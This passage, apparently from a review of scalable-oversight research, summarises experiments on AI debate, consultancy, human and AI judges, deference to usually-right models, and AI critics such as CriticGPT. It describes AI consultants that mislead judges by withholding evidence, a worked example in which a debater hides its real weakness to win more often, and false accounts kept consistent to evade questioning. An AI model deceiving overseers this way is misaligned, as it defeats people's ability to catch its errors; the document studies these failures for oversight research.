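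Irving and colleagues also played an informal game with people in all three roles. Two debaters argued over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult but recorded no formal results. If one debater said that a certain point was green and the other did not use their pixel to disprove it, the judge could take the claim as true without seeing that point.

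Two experiments in 2022 used text instead of pixels and human judges instead of an AI judge. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to defend either the right or the wrong answer to questions about a story. Each writer supplied a short argument and one to three excerpts, selected by highlighting the text, so every excerpt was genuine. The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds with the story, so they could see the source but had little time to search it. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' excerpts, and some saw the arguments as well.

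The table below shows the percentage of correct verdicts. Its rows group the questions by whether the wrong answer had tempted people who skimmed the story, people who read it in full, or both.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Only people who skimmed | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
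| Only people who read in full | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Excerpts raised accuracy by between 4 and 10 percentage points, and adding arguments lowered it by between 2 and 5. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had no clear effect. Showing judges only the excerpts is still a kind of debate, because writers with opposite goals chose them. However, judges did not always weigh the excerpts carefully. When judges also saw arguments, each additional excerpt made them about 4 points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading, but this made no difference to their accuracy.

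The writers in that study never replied to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments with further excerpts. It also used the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each verdict. After reading the counter-arguments, these judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly vanished under a new scoring rule that gave judges more reason to abstain when unsure.

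One of the debates shows why a genuine quote may not settle a dispute. The question was what an alien ship cared about most. One writer answered that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the other said to bounty hunters. Both quoted the same lines, in which the ship begs a passenger not to get hurt because its masters would be displeased. The second writer argued that such a demand was typical of bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but software that checks quotes would have verified the lines for both sides.

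### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues let the judge see the story only through quotes. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which 250 could be verified quotes. The platform highlighted these quotes and listed them in story order, which gave the judge some sense of context. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round. Michael and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, but kept human judges.

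| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 362 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 |
| AI | Debate | 87 | 78% | 127 |
| AI | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 |

When people did the arguing, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference. One reason is that GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in human debates. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it defended a wrong answer as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. Consultancy with GPT-4 was therefore a much easier test for the judge than consultancy with a skilled deceiver.

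The number of quotes does not explain the advantage of human debate. A consultant had the same total allowance as two debaters, but judges had seen 5.8% of the story by the end of the average human consultancy and only 3.5% by the end of the average human debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to rely on quotes because nobody can vouch for their claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it. The unspent pixel in the cat-and-dog game works the same way. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the consultancies began several months after the debates and the mix of participants changed over that time.

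Khan and colleagues obtained much better results from AI debaters. They used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument. A second model, without access to the story, then picked the most persuasive draft. Each debate lasted three rounds, and its transcript was limited to 900 words. Both people and AI systems served as judges.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
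| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the human experiments on consultancy and debate, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 60% figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over it is only approximate. Accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy, by ten points for people and 22 points for the AI judge. An AI judge that could read the full story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. In an earlier study, readers with unlimited time answered 89% of QuALITY's hard questions correctly. Khan and colleagues treat that as a low estimate for their own questions because they excluded ambiguous ones. People who saw fewer than 900 words of debate came fairly close to that 89%.

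Consultants could also use verified quotes, but these did not stop a skilled consultant from misleading the judge. The AI judge's accuracy fell as Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by choosing from more drafts, but rose when they did the same for debaters. The extra drafts helped consultants more when they defended wrong answers, whereas they helped debaters more when they defended right ones.

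### Hidden sources compared with tasks where nothing is hidden

These text experiments all test reading comprehension. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three of them, the debaters could read something the judge could not: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a hard science question. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were AI systems, and the debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone. It omits the image task, which only one judge model could attempt.

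| AI judge | Hidden source | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the debaters' own model | Better | Worse |

When the source was hidden from the judge, debate clearly helped three of the four judges, but it clearly helped only one when nothing was hidden. The last row is less relevant to supervision because the judge was as capable as the debaters. The two middle rows are closer to the intended use, and there Kenton and colleagues find little or no benefit from debate without a hidden source. On the hidden-source tasks, all four judges did best when they were allowed to read the source themselves, because some of the information was lost in the debate, even for a weak judge.

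Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which one debater picked its own answer and the other had to oppose it. This version compares more fairly with open consultancy, where the consultant also picks its answer. On the hidden-source tasks, the model picked the right answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with this debate. But when the model picked the wrong answer, judges caught the error much more often if it had an opponent.

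These two findings are compatible. Suppose a model is right on 88 of 100 questions. A judge who always agrees with it scores 88% and catches no errors. A judge who rejects ten of the right answers and six of the twelve wrong ones scores only 84% but catches half the errors. Whether the opponent is worth having depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

### Taking the quotations away

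Khan and colleagues tested what quotation contributes by removing it and leaving the debate otherwise unchanged, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. Debaters could use both quotes and arguments in the standard version, only quotes in a second version, and only arguments in a third. The AI judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy.

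Quotation accounts for part of debate's benefit for this judge. Without quotes, the side with the wrong answer could make up its own version of the story, and the judge could not tell which version was true. Once the judge had the quotes, the arguments did harm because they helped the side with the wrong answer explain away evidence against it. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because they make debates easier for people to read and resemble how people normally use language models.

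This test removed both the quoted passages and the check on them, so it does not show how much the check matters by itself. A judge might do nearly as well with unlabelled quotes if the debaters were mostly accurate. It might also ignore the labels. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to trust them. Separating these effects would require debates without the labels, or with false passages among the quotes. Chen and colleagues later removed quotation from a protocol that also includes self-audits and stated confidence.

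No equivalent result exists for human judges. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues gave human judges verified quotes in every debate and every consultancy, so the ten-point gains in those experiments cannot be attributed to quotation alone. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, but people can be wrong about how they reach decisions. The closest experimental evidence comes from Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study, in which excerpts helped human judges but arguments did not. However, those judges could also look at the story and click on an excerpt to see it in context, which judges cannot do when the source is hidden.

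### Decisive passages that nobody quoted

Two of the research teams read the transcripts of wrong verdicts to find out what had caused them. Both studies used human judges. Michael and colleagues analysed the sessions with human debaters and consultants, while the debaters and consultants in Khan and colleagues' study were AI systems. The figures are percentages of wrong verdicts, and one verdict can have several causes.

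| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | 52 | Not applicable | 74 | Not applicable |
| Side with the right answer used the evidence poorly | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
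| Quotes could not easily demonstrate the right answer | Not recorded | Not recorded | 5 | 26 |

The main problem in consultancy was that a consultant with the wrong answer quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would have disproved it. When judges asked for contrary evidence, they often got none, and could not tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed. In theory, a sophisticated judge can treat silence as a warning, but an honest consultant has no contrary passage to offer either, so the judge needs some other way to tell whether a consultant is honest.

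An opponent has a reason to supply the missing passage, but may not find it. In many of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues read, the story contained a quote that clearly proved the right answer or disproved the other side's claim, but the debater never used it. Some debaters wasted space repeating old quotes. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and poor choice of quotes contributed to two-thirds of those errors.

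Both teams expect these errors to become rarer as debaters get better at searching. That seems reasonable for missed passages, though the researchers knew the right answer when they decided which passages had been decisive. Better search would help less with the other causes. In a quarter of the failed debates, judges overlooked evidence they had been shown. In another quarter, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. One question in the single-turn study asked what showed a character's humility. The right answer was that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity in a certain bar. None of the three excerpts offered in support was explicit about this, so the judge had to infer it from how he behaved there.

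### Finding evidence or checking an argument

Kenton and colleagues object that the QuALITY results, including those of Khan and colleagues, may show only that debaters are good at finding relevant passages, in which case a search tool might do just as well. They point out that judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments, and that extra rounds did not make the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant loss when they cut their own debates from three rounds to one. If replies add nothing, the judge may be deciding from the opening quotes, and pointing out an opponent's mistakes may contribute little.

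Debate's weak results when no source is hidden from the judge support the objection. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debate on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debate beat the best single-model method on only one. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also did not improve when it heard GPT-4 debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the objection and reports that its results agree with Kenton and colleagues' mixed findings on tasks where nothing is hidden.

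A judge that has all the evidence can still reason badly from it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. The judge had all the premises, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but 11 of the 12 errors came from the judge's own faulty logic.

Part of the objection has a good answer. Consultants find passages too, and in both experiments with human judges they had the same total space as a pair of debaters. If only access to verified passages mattered, consultancy should have done as well as debate. Instead, people were ten points less accurate with human consultants in one experiment and with AI consultants in the other, even though those with human consultants had seen more of the story. The opponent in a debate contributed passages that the other side would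 have left out. Catching an error of omission, such as advice that ignores Schedule 3, is mostly a matter of finding the missing passage. An ordinary search tool might find it too, but only if the judge already knew what to look for.

The reply doesn't extend to errors of reasoning, and it is weaker where a consultant can choose its answer and is usually right. It also depends on having a trusted text to quote. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need other kinds of checkable evidence, such as simulations for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They note that much of a strong model's knowledge comes from training and may have no source it can easily cite. Kenton and colleagues are more doubtful, and suggest that a tool for verifying quotes may be an unrealistic stand-in for the help people would have when supervising systems more capable than themselves.

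## Experiments with people who already hold an opinion

A judge who has not read a story has no reason to prefer one answer about it, but people often already have beliefs about questions of public fact, and those beliefs may be wrong. If the manager with the warehouse lease is already sure that a tenant never owes more than notice, a debate about Schedule 3 has to change the manager's mind as well as supply a fact. Several recent experiments put human judges in this position.

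### Judges who start out wrong

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19 as true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They chose 68 judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, spent three rounds questioning either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. GPT-4o played every AI role, and the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer.

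The debaters could cite both reliable and misleading web articles, which the judges could not open. Rahman and colleagues do not describe any check that the citations matched the articles, and GPT-4o had expanded the search snippets that the debaters drew on. These citations were therefore much weaker evidence than verified quotes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. Each of the 507 participants completed one session. Participants assigned to supersonic aircraft, for example, first stated their general belief about whether such aircraft exist, then chose between two specific statements about the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so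 held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up because the idea was not viable. People who doubt that supersonic aircraft exist are more likely to choose the false statement.

Participants next either questioned a single consultant or read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants then answered the question again.

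The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts by human judges.

| Human judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, all | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| COVID-19, sceptics | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Technical topics, all | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Technical topics, right general belief | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
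| Technical topics, wrong general belief | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |

On the COVID-19 claims, judges finished ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). The advantage was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' gain was not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues also could not establish that debate's advantage differed between the two groups (p = 0.13). Sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else, so a sceptical outlook did not mean a judge was wrong about a particular claim. In the technical experiment, judges' general beliefs were much more closely tied to their initial answers, and only 20% of the debate judges with the wrong general belief began with the right specific answer.

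The COVID-19 comparison has a flaw that favours debate. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They were only slightly more accurate before the debates, but careful people may benefit more from hearing an argument. A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for climate claims and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two topics. Since the COVID-19 advantage was 10 points, the lower figure is probably the climate result.

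Carro and colleagues avoided the selection problem, but their debate group started with unusually low accuracy. Before the debate, 38 of its 92 members were right, when coin tosses would be expected to get 46 right. Afterwards, 53 were right. The improvement is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests), but a 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so these judges ended up perhaps a little better than guessing. Those with the wrong general belief were still right less than half the time. The consultancy group happened to start ten points higher, and the nine-point gap in final accuracy between the two groups is too small, with so few people, to rule out chance.

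In all ten technical topics, the true general belief was also that the advance is real, so the mistaken judges were always too doubtful. Real disputes lack this pattern, and the experiment did not test whether debate would correct people who believe in a technology that does not work. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without having domain experts check them, and a few are open to argument. For example, whether 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs" depends on what counts as an organ.

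### Who changed their minds

Final accuracy combines the effects of correcting judges who were wrong and misleading judges who were right. Both studies published enough detail to separate the two. The next table shows the share of judges who switched, separately for those who began wrong and those who began right.

| Experiment | Format | Began wrong, switched to right | Began right, switched to wrong |
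|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Technical topics | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Technical topics | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected no more of the initially mistaken judges than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from misleading fewer of the judges who were right at the start. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided their judges by initial confidence. At every confidence level, debate misled fewer of the judges who were initially right, but the differences in how many mistaken judges it corrected were not statistically significant.

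People tended to follow a lone consultant. On the COVID-19 claims, 75% of mistaken judges changed their answer when a consultant correctly contradicted them, and 51% of judges who were right changed theirs when a consultant wrongly contradicted them. In a debate, judges hear a defence of their answer as well as the case against it. That gives judges who are right a reason to keep their answer, but it does the same for judges who are mistaken.

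Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carried over to a related question. Another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question on a different one. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question and 58.4% on the new one, which was not significantly better than guessing. Because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the ordinary debates, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers. But the uncertainty on that difference is about 14 points either way, so the data are also consistent with a substantial loss. Readers may also have simply inferred the new answer, since the debaters had to keep their arguments consistent with a general belief. Someone who has learned that Concorde carried passengers can work out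 the answer about the accident.

### Confidence and votes

If judges know when they are likely to be right, a supervisor can act on their confident verdicts and send the others for further review. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure calibration, which is how closely judges' stated confidence matches how often they are right. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Always saying 50%, which gives no information, scores 0.25. Human judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse. They were overconfident in both formats, most of all when they claimed more than 80% confidence.

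Rahman and colleagues report how confidence changed in each belief group, but not Brier scores by group. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20 points after consultancy and 10 after debate. Among sceptics who stayed right, it rose by 10 points after consultancy and 17 after debate. They also combined verdict and confidence into one measure, which rises when a judge becomes surer of the truth or less sure of a falsehood. Debate raised this measure by about 15 points in both groups. Consultancy raised it by 7 for sceptics, which was not significant, and lowered it by 13 for judges with mainstream views.

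Carro and colleagues found the same danger in consultancy, where average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100 but accuracy did not improve. After debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too.

Judges in the debate and group-discussion experiments combined were right 61.3% of the time. Accuracy was 74.0% among verdicts given with confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among those at 85 or more. Only 27.6% of verdicts reached 85, so the remaining cases would need another way of deciding. Judges were overconfident even at that level, since a quarter of those verdicts were wrong. A supervisor could therefore use the ratings to rank verdicts, but not as probabilities of being right.

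Combining judges helped somewhat more. After the debates, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The weighted vote was right in two more groups out of 72, which is too few to show that it beats a plain vote.

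Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, and the plain vote did about that well. But in groups where most members held the wrong general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time after the debate, compared with 86% in the other groups.

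In a separate experiment, people read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, with much less consistent results.

| AI judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
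|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The comparison with people is uneven because most of these models already knew the facts and had to avoid being talked out of a correct answer, whereas the human judges started below 50%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain why AI judges gained so much in the experiments with hidden stories.

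Carro and colleagues created AI judges that started out wrong by instructing models to hold the false general belief. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro in this role improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its view may have been following the first instruction, so we can learn little from these figures about how a mistaken belief responds to evidence.

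Rahman and colleagues tried another way to imitate human judges, giving GPT-4o the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics of each person in their study. These AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew the judge's profile, compared with 70.1% for people, but they predicted people's decisions poorly. When an AI judge reviewed the same debate as the person it imitated, the two agreed only 66% of the time, compared with 68% when the AI judge had no profile.

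### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

In both debate studies, the consultant was wrong about half the time. Everyday use of AI is closer to open consultancy, where the AI picks its own side, and the AI is mostly right, so a person can do well without evaluating its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that this happened in an influential 2022 experiment, where Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model did better than either the model or people alone.

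The strategy is to answer the questions you know and defer to the AI on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30 answers out of 100 and guesses on the other 70, for an expected score of 65. The AI gets 70 right, spread evenly across the questions. With the strategy, the person can expect 30 correct answers of their own and 49 from the AI, for a score of 79. The pair scores higher than either would alone, although the person never examined any of the AI's arguments. The gain shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI is right on 98 questions, the strategy adds less than one point to the AI's score, and if the AI knows everything the person knows, the strategy adds nothing.

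Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in 399 records of people answering factual exam questions with the model's help. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering wrongly, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. A repeat with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If careful questioning had produced the good results, longer conversations should have done better. But this evidence is indirect, because people also talk longer about questions they find hard, and Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy probably contributed. They found no such pattern in reading-comprehension questions about stories that people had no time to finish, where few could have already known the answer.

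They then ran two experiments on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They chose these topics so that participants would know little about them beforehand. Neither experiment tested a full debate with replies.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, describes the first experiment in detail. In this chat experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a language model. The model, asked directly, was right on three of the four. Before the chat, half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers. Participants were right 55% of the time before any help. After the chat, those who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model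 every time.

Reading both arguments did make people more accurate on questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), which matter most for catching errors, with no detectable loss where the model was right. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit with AI judges, but with more false alarms. The human result needs repeating because it came from an exploratory analysis and each person saw only one question that the model got wrong. People who read the arguments also had worse Brier scores, perhaps because trusting a model that is right 75% of the time gives fairly good calibration.

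Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read those conversations to see how. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer in that conversation. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. The rest were mostly slips or lucky guesses. Looking for contradictions can catch errors, but it would fail against a system whose false account is consistent.

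The other experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For every question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, about the same as if they had copied GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the list's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

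Another ten people worked without AI help and also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 main participants, and two did worse than nearly all. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that seeing the AI's answer may have replaced people's own research more than it added to it.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and even more confident after their research, including when the answer was wrong. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

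People can reasonably become more confident in an answer when they search for errors and find none, so the measure to check is their average confidence across all the wrong answers. Suppose a person gives the AI's answer a 75% chance of being right, and their research exposes a wrong answer 40% of the time. If they find no error, their confidence should rise to 83%. But across ten wrong answers, it would fall to zero on four and rise to 83% on six, for an average of 50%. A well-calibrated person's average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall, but in this experiment it rose. Some of the rise could still be reasonable if people had at first trusted the AI less than its accuracy justified. The research also helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

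### What the comparisons leave open

The experiments tested different kinds of help against different baselines.

| Experiment | Help tested | Baseline | Could people have known the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Three-round debate | Consultant wrong about half the time | Sometimes: 61–63% right at the start |
| Technical topics | Three-round debate | Consultant wrong half the time | Rarely: 41–51% right at the start |
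| Chat | One argument for each answer, without replies | Chat with an AI whose own answer is right 75% of the time | Rarely: 55% right at the start |
| Online research | AI-written research questions | An AI answer that is right 75% of the time | They could look it up: 73% right without AI |

The choice of baseline could reverse the result. On the COVID-19 claims, people were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, and it chose correctly 70% of the time, they would be right about 70% of the time, the same as with debate. A consultant that was right more often would beat debate on accuracy, but people would still accept 63% of its wrong answers, whereas judges of the debates were wrong only 30% of the time.

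No one has yet run this comparison with people and a full debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with a leading model that picks its own answer. They also warn that knowing or guessing which answer the AI prefers may sway a person before any debate begins. The debates on COVID-19 and technical topics excluded this influence, because two copies of the same model argued assigned sides and the judge never learned which answer the model would have given.

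All four experiments scored people only on choosing between two answers, not on finding an error. Rahman and colleagues also collected a written justification with every final verdict, which could show how often judges who chose the right answer could also explain why it was right.

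## Experiments on criticism of one's own work and of another's

Experiments on critiques are a more direct test of whether anyone finds the error than experiments on verdicts, because a critique has to state what is wrong. They are also relevant to the self-audit rule.

### Three kinds of self-criticism

Researchers use "self-criticism" for three different arrangements. In self-review, a model answers a question and then, in the same conversation, must say what is wrong with its answer. In fresh-copy review, a new copy of the same model reads the answer without the conversation that produced it. In a self-audit, a debater admits a weakness in its own argument while still trying to win the debate.

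Only the self-audit gives the critic a reason to withhold criticism. In the lease dispute, suppose the debater arguing for a free exit has read Schedule 3. It could satisfy the rule by admitting either that the schedule may apply or that the notice might arrive late if the manager sends it by post.

Suppose the manager accepts the free exit 10% of the time after an honest admission about Schedule 3, and 80% of the time if nobody mentions the schedule. The opponent finds the schedule in 75% of debates, and the manager then always rejects the advice. A debater that mentions only the post wins 20% of the time (25% × 80%), twice as often as one that admits the real problem. Admitting it would win more often only if the opponent missed fewer than one in eight such passages.

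A debater with the right answer also has to name a weakness, even if its argument has no serious one. If both sides always name a minor weakness, the judge learns nothing from the admissions.

### AI critiques for human reviewers

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. People listed every flaw they could find in each summary. Some of them also saw up to eight AI-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

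People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques to help them. When the same model wrote both the summary and the critiques, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

People might have reported more flaws because they believed bad critiques. To check, Saunders and colleagues had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% without. The writers also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. The valid share was similar, at 71% with AI critiques and 73% without, while the number of valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

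Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model that can recognise a bad answer can explain what is wrong with it. They had a model write two answers to the same question and then chose between them in two ways:

- **Recognition:** they took the answer that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Explanation:** the model wrote a critique of each answer, people rated how serious a flaw each critique had exposed, and the answer with the less serious flaw won.

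They compared both choices with the model's average answer, which measures how well it produces answers. On summaries, recognition picked better answers than critiques did, and larger models did not narrow the gap. The model apparently had information about quality that its critiques left out. That information may not have been about particular flaws, since a model could also mark a summary down because its style resembled a careless writer's. The gap also appeared on logic puzzles, but critiques did better than recognition on addition and reading comprehension, where software with the correct answers replaced the human raters. A self-audit has the same limit as a critique, because it can contain only the doubts that a debater can put into words.

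Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues studied critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family of models. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so raters had a known error to look for. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

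Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language Python, reviewed the code by hand and took about 50 minutes per example. Human raters then judged the critiques without knowing their source. They found that both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. On mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers were a fair sample of the people OpenAI paid for this work, but McAleese and colleagues expect that some programmers could outperform the models.

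The AI critics also reported far more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Training reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Contractors who were given CriticGPT's critique as a draft often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's, so people helped mainly by filtering its comments. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with the critic's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

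McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers did so only 6% of the time. The comparison was not controlled, because the answers reviewed with critiques were those CriticGPT had flagged. CriticGPT still found real errors that the first reviewer had missed, though about three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

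### What false criticisms cost

A critic can catch more bugs by listing more possible ones. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. They could adjust this trade-off by making CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter, but did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

Suppose a reviewer has 100 answers to check, ten of which contain a serious error, and needs six minutes to check each criticism. One critic writes short critiques and another writes long ones.

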